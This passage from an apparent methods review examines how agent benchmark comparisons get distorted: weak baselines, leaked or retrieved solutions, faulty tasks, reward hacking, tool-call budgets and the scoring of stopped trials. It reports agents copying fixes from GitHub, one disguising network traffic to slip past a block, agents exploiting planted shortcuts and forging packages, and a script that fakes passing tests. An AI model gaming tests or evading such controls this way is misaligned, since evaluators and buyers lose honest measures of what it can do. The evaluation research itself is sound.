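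An untuned baseline can make an improvement look much larger than it is. The starting harnesses in HarnessOpt-Bench are deliberately basic. On OfficeQA, the most successful pairing of model and coding tool raised the held-out score from 34% to about 78%. But mini-SWE-agent, a general-purpose harness that nobody had adapted to OfficeQA, scored 73% with the same model. The gain was therefore about 44 points over the starting harness but only about 5 over a reasonable alternative. Even the 5-point gain is somewhat inflated, because that pairing was the best of fifteen on this benchmark.

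### Reusing a public test set

A research field can overfit to a test set even if every team follows the rules. RoleFlow takes its 131 HumanEval and 341 MBPP test problems from AFlow's split, and HierFlow tests on sets of the same sizes. Researchers tend to publish and build on methods that score well on such problems, so the field selects methods on the test set across many papers.

This bias grows slowly if each new method is independent of earlier test results. In the example with 5-point errors, going from ten variants to a hundred raised it from 7.7 to 12.5 points. The bias can grow much faster when developers use earlier results to choose what to try next. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that a research agent with repeated access to one validation set could in principle tune itself to the individual samples. The paper still treats the gap in ordinary machine-learning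 research as small and asks why it stays small.

Agents are a harder case, because a developer who can read the test tasks can write their solutions into the harness. Kapoor and colleagues note that a lookup table could score 100% on many agent benchmarks. They therefore recommend keeping test sets secret. They also hold benchmark makers responsible for preventing shortcuts, since checking every agent for shortcuts is much more work.

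Keeping a test set secret prevents outsiders from checking its tasks and grading. Kapoor and colleagues found that the evaluations of STeP and LATS had counted some failed tasks as successes and left out a few tasks. They could find these errors because the benchmarks and the agents' code were public. Secret test sets can also go unused. VeRO, for example, used GAIA's public validation set instead.

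Regular releases are a compromise between secret and public test tasks. A benchmark's makers publish the development tasks and the grading code, keep the newest tasks secret while systems are tested on them, and then release those tasks for inspection. VERSE could use its March and July tests because its benchmark adds new tasks every month. Scores from different months are not directly comparable, so each new release requires rerunning the older systems.

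## Leaked answers and faulty tasks

A test can be unfair even when a system's developers have not seen the tasks. The solution may be in the model's training data, the agent may find it during the trial, or the grader may accept a shortcut. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found leaked solutions and gamed graders in the logs of its agent evaluations.

### Solutions in the training data

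SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public repositories, and AI companies train their models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per task to elicit memorised details. All three models reproduced the original fix or the task text for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the corrected line of code and its line number. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the solutions, but it does not measure how much this raised their scores.

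This kind of leak mainly distorts comparisons between models. Two harnesses that run the same model draw on the same memorized answers. If the model solves a task from memory in both, they get the same result on that task, which shrinks the measured gap between them.

### Answers fetched during a trial

Leaks during the trial can favour one harness over another. In Liu and Han's early runs, which had network access, DeepSeek and Qwen agents fetched the project developers' own fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 trials (71%). Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen trials, 96% of those that retrieved the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all the pass rates from these runs. They had relied on the prompt alone to keep agents offline, and then blocked the network instead.

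Suppose a system retrieves the answer on a share r of tasks. It passes those tasks with probability q and the others with probability p. Its expected score is then

score = (1 − r)·p + r·q

Two harnesses with the same p differ in score by (r_A − r_B)·(q − p), even though they are equally good at the work. With p = 71% and q = 96%, a harness that let the agent retrieve 71% of the fixes would lead an equally good offline harness by about 18 points. If both harnesses let the agent retrieve 71%, a true gap of 10 points would shrink to about 3. These figures are illustrative, since agents may look up answers more often on some kinds of task than on others.

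The retrieval share depends on whether the harness offers web search, what it leaves in the working folder, and how it words the prompt. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports more attempts to find the answer when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

Jain's article comes from Cursor, which sells a coding agent. Cursor reran two public benchmarks in a stricter harness that removed the repository's history and blocked internet access except for package downloads. The table shows four of the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Cursor tested on SWE-bench Multilingual. The ranks are calculated from the published scores.

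| System | Standard harness, % | Strict harness, % | Drop, points | Rank, standard / strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 | 1 / 1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 | 9 / 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 | 10 / 11 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 | 15 / 8 |

The lower ranks are only fractions of a point apart, so noise probably explains some of the changes. The drops were larger on SWE-bench Pro, at 14.1 points for Opus 4.8 and 20.7 for Composer 2.5, but Opus 4.6 again dropped by less than 1 point. Cursor sells products that compete with those it tested, and the article recommends private benchmarks like Cursor's own CursorBench. However, Cursor's own model, Composer, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. The strict harness also blocks legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so copied answers don't explain all of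 each drop.

Agents often look up answers to tasks they could have solved anyway. Cursor's audit found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. Those successes account for about 55 of its 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points under the strict harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. A frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked. Some of the other 114 might have failed on any rerun. Comparing how many tasks change from pass to fail with how many change from fail to pass shows how much of such a drop is noise. In a separate study that Dan and colleagues cite, blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes, a split far too uneven to be random variation.

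Research agents that search the web have the same problem. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the search agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set, the agent opened pages containing both the question and the answer. They estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4 points, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That estimate matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which its searches returned no benchmark-related page (20.8%). The estimate is weak because a score on 77 questions has a standard error of more than 4 points, and the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

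A harness can also give the agent the answers. The Terminal-Bench team removed two harnesses from its leaderboard for this. OB-1 contained encrypted solutions, and Pilot uploaded each task's test files during setup, which its maker called an accident. A third harness, ForgeCode, sometimes downloaded a solution and put it in the agent's instruction file, and the team rescored those trials as failures. Anyone comparing these harnesses with the model held fixed would have attributed the gains from leaked answers to the harness's design.

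The research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes all repository history later than the issue, to keep agents from retrieving the answers. Some harnesses run web searches outside the agent's container, so blocking the container's network access is not always enough. Dan and colleagues therefore also switch off the search tools and let the container contact only the model. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model, but the block stopped it.

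### Shortcuts that the grader rewards

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the intended task. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks. Agents tried to improve their score on a public test set, and the researchers then scored the result on a held-out set without the shortcut. In one task, the same entities, such as users, appear in both the training data and the public test. Each entity has its own offset that the other features cannot predict, so an agent can look up the offset instead of learning the general pattern. In another task, public test rows have near-copies in the training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no method can reliably exceed 50% accuracy without using the shortcut.

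Two language models judged the runs of seven agents and classified 57.1% as reward hacking. On the coin-flip task, the median gap between public and held-out accuracy was 0.250 for runs judged as hacking and 0.005 for the others. A typical run judged as hacking might score 75% in public and 50% on held-out data. On the other two tasks, the median gap in prediction error was 1.005 for runs judged as hacking and 0.012 for the rest. The judges could see the held-out scores, so Prasad and colleagues treat these differences as a check that the labels are coherent, not as independent proof that they are right.

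Public scores would overstate the ability of some agents more than others. The judges classified 76.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs as reward hacking, but only 20.8% of Kimi K2.5's, partly because Kimi often logged no experiments. The seven agents ran in three harnesses, which could explain some of the differences. To check, Prasad and colleagues moved two agents to OpenCode, the harness that the other four non-Claude models already used. The rate rose by 4.7 points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and neither change was significant. Each comparison had only about 100 matched runs, so a moderate harness effect remains possible. Adding a rule against shortcuts to the prompt lowered the average rate by just 6.2 points, but the effect varied widely between agents. The rate fell by 24.4 points for GPT-5.4 and rose by 8.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

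Coding benchmarks can have similar flaws. SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its grading tests in the container the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks by replacing Python with a program that prints "PASSED", without editing any source code. Some real agents forged software packages that they could not download. Dan and colleagues now copy only the agent's code changes into a clean container and grade them there.

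### The Terminal-Bench 2.0 audit

Faulty tasks can also make correct work fail. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found that 59.4% of them had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. One hidden test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description. A system that has seen the fix can supply the name, so a task like this can test memory or retrieval instead. On another task, for example, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from Django's release notes that the tests required but the description did not.

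Terminal-Bench 2.0 had undergone human review and attempts to exploit its tests before release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, and some tasks had more than one kind. They combined user reports, records of past trials and reviews by language models to find the defects. Human maintainers approved the repairs.

| Defect | Tasks | Example |
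|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagree | 16 | Tests required a database file to stay unchanged, but the instructions did not |
| Something outside the task changed after release | 12 | A software package or website changed |
| Unsuitable environment or resources | 8 | The reference solution ran out of memory |

The repaired tasks became Terminal-Bench 2.1. Across the agents tested, the average pass rate rose on 17 of the 28 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. Five tasks accounted for 63% of the total change. One of them requires a program that works in both C and Python. Its pass rate rose from 5% to 80% because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. The largest fall, from 53% to 37%, was on a task whose broken setup had left the tests with nothing to check answers against.

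The changes on these 28 tasks add about 4 points to the average score on all 89. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points, and moved up three places. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents usually failed them even after the repair.

The ranking of the 19 agents barely changed. Its Spearman correlation with the old ranking was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 means identical rankings. For 19 agents without ties, that corresponds to a typical move of about 1.6 places. The audit can still matter to a buyer choosing between agents with adjacent ranks. Some of the movement may be noise, because the comparison used separate trials on each version.

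### What SWE-Bench Pro V2 repaired

After auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 of the tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642 in the new version.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
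|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions reveal part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the required change | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

These 480 tasks make up 66% of the original set. They include every task that received an edit of its own, and 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, for instance to run fewer irrelevant tests, so the figure does not mean that two-thirds of the tasks were broken. To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

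The two repair projects use different fixes when instructions and tests conflict. Buchanan and colleagues more often relax the tests, because adding the missing requirement to the instructions reveals part of the solution. Dan and colleagues correct the instructions and discard tasks whose tests are wrong, because weaker tests would change what the benchmark measures. This second approach avoids adding new mistakes to the tests, but it leaves fewer tasks and may make the remaining ones easier.

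On the repaired set, eleven systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, they scored between 52.9% and 98.0%. Dan and colleagues chose those tasks partly because several model families had failed them, so the subset may be biased against the models whose failures they used.

### When faults change the order

Let e_A(x) be the amount by which a fault raises or lowers system A's chance of passing task x, and e_B(x) the same for system B. The expected measured gap is then

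measured gap = D + the average of e_A(x) − e_B(x) over the tasks

A fault that affects both systems equally on every task cancels out. If a share f of the tasks is impossible for everyone, both scores fall and the measured gap is (1 − f) times the gap on the remaining tasks. With 30% of tasks impossible, a 5-point lead on the others would appear as 3.5 points. The order on the working tasks stays the same, but the smaller gap is harder to detect. Repairing the broken tasks could still change the order if they favour one system.

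Tests that accept wrong solutions often affect systems unequally. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and corrected the program that reads their results. Amazon's agent had led the runner-up, devlo, by four tasks, but seven of its accepted solutions were wrong, compared with three of devlo's, so the two were tied. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used stricter tests and rejected 19.8% of 11,041 previously accepted solutions. The leading agent, TRAE, fell to fifth, and the rank correlation between the new and original leaderboards was 0.82. The new tests were also faulty on 53 tasks and had to be corrected, so stricter tests need to be audited too.

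Comparisons of harnesses are especially sensitive to faults that occur in only one of them. Before Terminal-Bench 2.1, the AI company Z.ai had adapted the task environments to Claude Code, partly by installing a package of system tools that the agent crashed without. Buchanan and colleagues report that these fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the harnesses Pi and OpenCode exposed agents to a copy of Node, which runs JavaScript, that differed from the grader's. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component with the wrong copy and the grader crashed. This never happened in mini-SWE-agent. Two of the harnesses also failed to install in some of the original task environments, so Dan and colleagues advise benchmark makers to check that common harnesses run in every environment.

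## Tool-call budgets

A comparison is unfair if one system can search the web ten times and the other a hundred, even if the tasks and grading are sound. A common remedy is to limit tool calls. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines such limits and tests how agents behave under them, mainly using agents that answer questions by searching the web.

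### A separate maximum for each tool

Suppose an agent system π has K tools. Its budget is a list b = (b₁, …, b_K), where bᵢ is the most calls it may make to tool i on one question. Let cᵢ(x; π) be the number of calls it actually makes to tool i on question x. Its accuracy under the budget is

Acc_b(π) = the share of questions x that π answers correctly, subject to cᵢ(x; π) ≤ bᵢ for every tool i and every question x

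The limits apply to each question separately, so an agent cannot carry unused calls from an easy question over to a hard one. They also apply to each tool separately. The search agents had one tool that returns a list of search results and another that fetches a page. A cap of 10 allows ten searches and ten page visits, and the trial stops when either runs out. For an agent that mostly searches, this is much stricter than a shared cap of 20.

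The budget is fixed in advance, while the realised cost depends on what the agent does. Liu and colleagues calculate it in money:

C(x; π) = c_token(x; π) + Σᵢ cᵢ(x; π) · Pᵢ

Here c_token is the model provider's charge for the tokens used on question x, and Pᵢ is the price of one call to tool i. The token charge covers new input, output and cached input, which is repeated text billed at a lower rate. Pᵢ is $0.001 for both searches and page visits, based on average costs in the paper's experiments.

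### Equal caps and unequal use

Liu and colleagues first tested a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and answered the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The last row adds the Budget Tracker, which shows the agent how many calls it has left.

| Agent | Cap per tool | Accuracy, % | Searches per question | Page visits per question | Cost per question, cents |
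|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Standard | 30 | 10.5 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Standard | 100 | 12.6 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 |

Raising the search cap from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question, because the standard agent usually stops when it has a plausible answer or gets stuck. It reached the cap on 9.2% of questions with a cap of 30, 0.8% with a cap of 50, and none with a cap of 100, so the cap of 100 was equivalent to no cap for this agent.

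Accuracy was still 2.1 points higher with a cap of 100 calls than with a cap of 30. If the higher cap caused the whole gain, the extra calls must have let the agent correctly answer nearly a quarter of the questions that had reached the 30-call limit. That is about twice its overall success rate, on questions that were probably harder than average, so some of the gain is likely to be noise.

The same cap can also restrict one model more than another. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, searched more and reached the limit of 30 on 42.8% of questions. Raising the cap to 100 increased its accuracy only from 9.0% to 10.0%.

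The difference in tool use was far larger for BATS, a more elaborate harness from the same study. BATS plans its searches, checks each proposed answer and starts new attempts while calls remain. With a cap of 100 calls per tool, it scored 24.6% on BrowseComp with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly double the standard agent's 12.6%. But it averaged 87 searches and 14 page visits per question and cost about $1.10, eleven times as much as the standard agent, so its higher score under the same cap does not show that it is the better design. For a fairer test, Liu and colleagues ran the standard agent repeatedly until its budget ran out and took a majority vote of its answers. On 200 BrowseComp questions, BATS was more accurate than the vote at similar cost.

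### Telling the agent its budget

The Budget Tracker adds a short note after every tool result, giving the calls used and remaining for each tool. With a cap of 10 calls, an agent using it matched the accuracy of the standard agent with a cap of 100 and cost 31% less. It cost 31% more than the standard agent at the same cap because it used more of its allowed calls.

Liu and colleagues then tested the tracker with three models on three benchmarks. They capped each tool at 100 calls and ran each condition three times. Two of the benchmarks were BrowseComp-ZH, which has 289 questions in Chinese, and HLE-Search, which has 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that require searching.

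| Model | BrowseComp, % without / with tracker | BrowseComp-ZH, % without / with | HLE-Search, % without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 / 14.6 | 31.5 / 32.9 | 20.5 / 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 / 10.7 | 26.5 / 28.7 | 14.7 / 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 / 14.0 | 29.1 / 31.1 | 20.5 / 23.0 |

Most of these gains are small relative to the variation between runs. If the published error figures are standard deviations across runs, six of the nine gains are at most about two standard errors, and a t-test with three runs on each side requires nearly three for significance. But all nine gains are positive, and if the tracker had no effect, nine independent results would all have the same sign only once in 256 times. This is good evidence that the tracker helped on these questions, by an average of 1.9 points. It is weaker evidence about new questions, because all three models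 answered the same questions.

On SWE-bench Verified, the effect was much larger. Gemini 3 Flash ran in mini-SWE-agent with a shared cap on all tool calls.

| Cap | Solved, % without / with tracker | Calls per task, without / with | Token cost, cents, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8 / 55.4 | 46.0 / 45.7 | 18.5 / 18.9 |
| 70 | 63.0 / 70.0 | 53.6 / 55.1 | 21.6 / 23.3 |

A gain of 18.6 points on 500 tasks is too large to be noise. Without the tracker, the agent used 46 of its 50 calls on average, so the cap must have ended many trials. The tracker most likely helps because an agent informed of its limit submits a fix before it runs out of calls. Raising the cap to 70 calls reduced the gain to 7 points, as we would expect if the tracker mainly prevents unfinished work.

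The tracker's first prompt also advises the agent to send three to five varied queries at once when at least 70% of the budget remains, and a single focused query when less than 30% remains. Some of the gain on the search benchmarks may come from this advice rather than from the reported numbers. The coding experiment used nearly the same prompt, adapted to shell commands.

Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, separated the effect of telling a model its budget from the effect of adding text to the prompt. They asked a small open model to repair 136 short Python functions, four times each, with a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. In one group of runs, a sentence in the prompt stated the cap, and in another it was replaced by a neutral sentence of similar length saying that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations.

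| Condition | Solved, % |
|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5 |
| Cap, neutral sentence | 60.7 |
| Cap, sentence stating the cap | 57.9 |

The agent scored 2.8 points lower when told the cap than when given a neutral sentence (95% interval for the difference, −6.2 to +0.7). Without the neutral sentence as a control, announcing the cap would have appeared to add 4.4 points. Updating the agent on its remaining tokens after every attempt did not help either.

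This result does not refute the SWE-bench gain. An agent with two attempts has little to plan, and a model can count its calls more easily than its tokens. Nabi and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the experiment with a limit on rounds of interaction. But their neutral sentence added 7.2 points, more than any of the nine gains on the search benchmarks. A proper control for the Budget Tracker would keep the strategic advice and replace the call counts with an uninformative status line.

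Agents also differ in how well they manage a budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) asked five frontier agents to estimate, at each step, how much more of a resource they would need. An agent's general strength correlated with its budget awareness at only about 0.35. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), most models made fewer calls when told that calls were expensive, but they systematically exceeded their stated budgets. The harness therefore has to enforce a cap as well as announce it.

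A comparison under a tight cap partly measures how well each system manages its budget. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many runs exhausted a budget of 5 million tokens, and some agents improved substantially when the researchers removed the limit. Agents can also stop too early. In another run, an agent submitted a partial file of 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Training can improve budget management. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gave agents feedback on their total and remaining budgets during training, and the best training methods made them more successful within limits on steps, tokens or API calls.

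### What counts as one call

Researchers can count tool calls in several ways. Liu and colleagues formally define a budget as a limit on how many times an agent can invoke a tool. But their search tool accepts a list of queries in one invocation, and they tell the agent in its prompt that each query uses one unit of the budget. A search with five queries therefore uses one unit under the formal definition and five under the prompt.

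An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Two harnesses work on the same question, and each needs the results of 12 searches and the text of 4 pages. Two of the searches time out at first and succeed when repeated. Harness A sends one query or page address per call, and the model repeats the failed searches. Harness B sends three batches of four queries and one batch of four addresses, and its search tool repeats failed queries automatically.

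| What the evaluator counts | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls made by the model | 18 | 4 |
| Queries and addresses in those calls | 18 | 16 |
| Requests sent to the search engine and websites | 18 | 18 |
| Successful requests | 16 | 16 |

Harness A would stop just over halfway through the job under a shared cap of 10 tool calls, while B would finish with six calls left. A cap on outgoing requests would affect both equally. If harness B instead gave the whole job to a subagent (a second agent with its own conversation), the main agent's log would show only one call.

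A single call can do even more work if it runs code. *ProgAgent* (2026) distinguishes direct tool calling, where the model requests each call and reads the result, from programmatic tool calling, where it writes a program that calls many tools. The program can loop over a list and print only the results the model needs. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), requesting 48 tool calls took 5,097 tokens with direct calling and 3,535 with programmatic calling. With few calls, programmatic calling used more tokens because it needed longer instructions.

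*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh et al., 2026) measured how much work real tool calls contain by giving Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 different tools for the same office tasks. The figures below are medians and rates on TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company with 174 tasks.

| Tools | Logged calls per task | Contents of one call | Calls that succeed, % | Exact repeats, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
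| Fixed tools, called directly | 14.0 | 1 operation | 93.3 | 16.2 |
| Fixed tools, called from a program | 8.8 | about 2 operations | 65.2 | 3.8 |
| Shell only | 12.8 | 4 commands | 92.1 | 0.3 |

Agents with only a shell logged almost as many calls as agents with fixed tools, but each shell call typically contained four commands. That figure understates the work done, because it counts a command inside a loop only once. The shell agents also scored 22 to 25 points higher on these tasks. An equal cap on calls would have allowed them more operations, and those extra operations may partly explain their higher scores.

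Whether failed calls count toward the budget also affects the comparison. About a third of the program calls failed, compared with 7% of the direct calls, so counting failures would use up more of the programmatic harness's budget. Some failures use resources, such as a search that times out and may still cost money, but the harness can reject a badly formatted request without contacting the tool.

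One practical way to count tool calls is to route every request through a single gateway, including those from subagents, programs and automatic retries. This works well for web searches and paid databases. It does not work for shell commands that run inside the agent's own container, for which a limit on tokens or computing time is more informative.

Parallel calls create a similar problem for step limits. In *W&D*, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-5 to make a set number of tool calls per step on 100 BrowseComp questions. With a limit of 10 steps, it scored 44% with one call per step and 56% with eight, but the second agent could make about eight times as many calls. When both agents could make about 50 calls in total, the one making one call per step for up to 50 steps scored 60%, and the one making five per step for up to 10 steps scored 53%. The 7-point gap is uncertain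 with only 100 questions, but the ranking may well depend on whether the evaluator matches steps or calls.

### Five agents against one

A cap can also disadvantage a design that needs more calls than another before it produces anything useful. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) compared a team of five agents with a single agent on an invented physics problem. The agents studied the paths of moving bodies and proposed the law behind them. A program scored the proposals in levels. The first level required the main force, the second a correction to it, and the third a hidden property of the bodies. Both systems used Gemini models and the same analysis tools.

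In a first experiment, each system had 20 minutes. The team reached level 3 in all eight runs, while the single agent reached only level 1. But the team made 92 to 169 model calls per run, and the single agent made 10 to 14. Shetty and Braga-Neto therefore repeated the comparison with equal caps on model calls. Model calls go to the language model rather than to its tools, but capping them raises the same questions as a tool-call budget.

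With a cap of 15 tool calls, each member of the team had about three, too few to finish a discussion. The team and the single agent both reached only level 1 in all eight runs. With a cap of 40, the team reached level 3 or higher in five of eight runs, while the single agent stayed at level 1 in all eight. The one-sided p-value was 0.031, but the researchers had planned to correct for tests at three caps. After the tie at 15, this p-value could not pass the corrected threshold, whatever the result at the third cap.

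The harness explains part of the change. At the end of a round, it could pass on feedback from a program that fits force laws to the data. With a cap of 15, the team received this feedback twice across eight runs. With a cap of 40, the team received it once in seven of the eight runs, while the single agent received it once in total. If each of k agents needs r calls per round, a cap of B calls allows B/(k·r) rounds, and a team that cannot complete one round benefits little from more members.

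Equal call counts did not guarantee equal costs. With a cap of 130 calls, four of the five team runs used all their calls and reached level 3. Four of the five single-agent runs hit a spending limit after 109 to 125 calls, which suggests that the single agent's calls cost more on average. The five-agent team overshot the cap of 15 by up to four calls, because several agents could start a call before the counter stopped them.

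The team's lead depended on the second level, which required the exponent of the correction term to be within 0.3 of the true value, 3.5. The team's proposals clustered near 3.4 and the single agent's near 3.0. When Shetty and Braga-Neto instead tested how well each proposed correction fitted held-out data, both systems passed, so this experiment does not show that the team was better at physics.

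### Calls, tokens or money

Liu and colleagues give three reasons for limiting calls instead of tokens. Calls directly determine how much outside information an agent can collect, earlier studies already use call limits, and it is hard to predict how many tokens a long task will need. Nabi and colleagues cite a study by Bai and colleagues (2026) in which token use on the same task varied up to thirtyfold between runs. A call cap also means the same thing for models with different tokenizers, and price changes do not affect it.

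The main objection to capping tool calls is that they account for only a small part of the cost. The standard search agent made 15.6 calls per question with a cap of 100. At $0.001 each, these calls cost about 1.6 cents out of a total of 9.9, and tokens accounted for the rest. A call cap doesn't directly limit token use, so a harness can still add planning and checking stages that use only the model. In BATS, for example, the checking stage alone generated about 12,000 tokens per question.

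An agent that makes more tool calls can cost less to run. In the experiments with parallel calls, an agent that made one call per step reached 66% accuracy for $102.50 per 100 questions, while one that made three calls per step reached 68% for $65.70. The reported step counts imply that the second agent made at least as many tool calls in total, but it needed fewer model calls to process the results. A cap on tool calls would have penalised the cheaper design. Such caps also reward agents for packing more work into each call, and the budget-trained agents in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents* learned to batch their API calls.

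Token caps count the model's reasoning, but they can overstate the cost of long conversations. When Claude Opus 4.8 used fixed tools in Mak and colleagues' study, about 90% of its tokens were cached input, which providers bill at a discount. GPT-5.5 used 36% fewer tokens on TheAgentCompany when it called fixed tools from a program than when it used a shell, but the cost per task was almost the same, at $0.54 and $0.56. An evaluator who sets a token cap therefore has to specify how cached tokens count.

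A money cap covers both calls and tokens in the unit a buyer needs, but it makes results depend on prices, so a discount from one provider gives its model more attempts. The same cap can also limit an agent in one harness but not in another. Liu and Han compared three harnesses using the same model and tasks, and found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. That difference matters to a buyer, but a researcher who wants to know which search strategy finds more with the same number of queries should cap queries instead.

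The cap should therefore limit whatever is scarce in the setting studied. If a database allows 50 queries a day, a call cap is realistic. If searches cost a tenth of a cent and the model's reasoning costs far more, a cap on tokens or money is better. With any unit, testing at several caps is safer than testing at one, since the Budget Tracker's advantage on SWE-bench Verified was 18.6 points at 50 calls and 7 points at 70.

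## Step, stage and time limits

Besides tool calls, harnesses cap the number of steps in a trial, its running time, the memory the agent's programs can use, and the number of tokens in one response or in the whole trial. When one of these limits stops a trial early, the evaluator has to decide how to score the unfinished work, and that choice can change which system wins.

### Scoring an unfinished trial

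The strictest rule counts every stopped trial as a failure. Many coding benchmarks instead grade the work as it stands, for example by running the tests on whatever is in the repository. If the task is a question, the harness can switch off the tools and ask the model for its best answer. Other benchmarks give partial credit for partly correct work, and some evaluators leave stopped trials out of the score.

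Suppose that a limit stops a share L of a system's trials, that the system passes a share p of the trials it finishes, and that a stopped trial earns an average credit of v. Then

score = (1 − L)·p + L·v

If the evaluator excludes stopped trials, the score is p. In an invented example, harness A works fast, finishes 95% of its trials and passes 70% of those it finishes. Harness B is slower and more careful, and it finishes 70% of its trials and passes 85% of those it finishes.

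| Rule for stopped trials | Average credit for a stopped trial, %, A / B | Score, %, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 0 / 0 | 66.5 / 59.5 |
| Grade the work as it stands | 20 / 40 | 67.5 / 71.5 |
| Force a final answer | 30 / 50 | 68.0 / 74.5 |
| Give partial credit | 50 / 60 | 69.0 / 77.5 |
| Exclude | none | 70.0 / 85.0 |

System A leads by 7 points if trials stopped by a limit count as failures, but system B leads by 15 if the evaluator excludes them. Excluding them inflates B's score because trials tend to hit limits on hard tasks, which leaves B with an easier set of tasks than A.

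Partial credit can make unfinished work score almost as well as finished work. *SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven model configurations on tasks in the 3D graphics program Blender. In one task, the agent watches an object's parts open and close and must reproduce the movement. The score depends on the largest position error in metres, so if the only moving part is a drawer that should slide out 40 centimetres, an agent that never touches it still gets about 60 points out of 100. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro moved 13 of the 391 movable parts and scored 59.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 moved 255 and scored 63.7.

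Excluding tasks is easier to defend when the evaluator's infrastructure has failed, but it still leaves the score uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. A system that passes 70% of 477 tasks could score from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

Liu and Han exclude trials ruined by an infrastructure fault and grade the rest on the repository the agent left behind, even if a limit stopped the agent. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode allowed 32,000 output tokens per response and did not ask the model to continue after a response was cut off. This ended 34 of its 447 trials, and 33 of those failed, mostly with the repository untouched. Claude Code hit its own response cap in 52 trials, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one trial ended there. Claude Code led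 OpenCode by 7.9 points under the main grading rule, and by 3.4 points when Liu and Han dropped every task on which either harness had hit a limit or lost a trial to a fault.

A buyer should use the 7.9-point figure, because failing to resume after being cut off is part of how OpenCode works. The 3.4-point figure helps explain the gap, but it covers only the tasks that both harnesses finished.

### Limits that stop trials without changing the score

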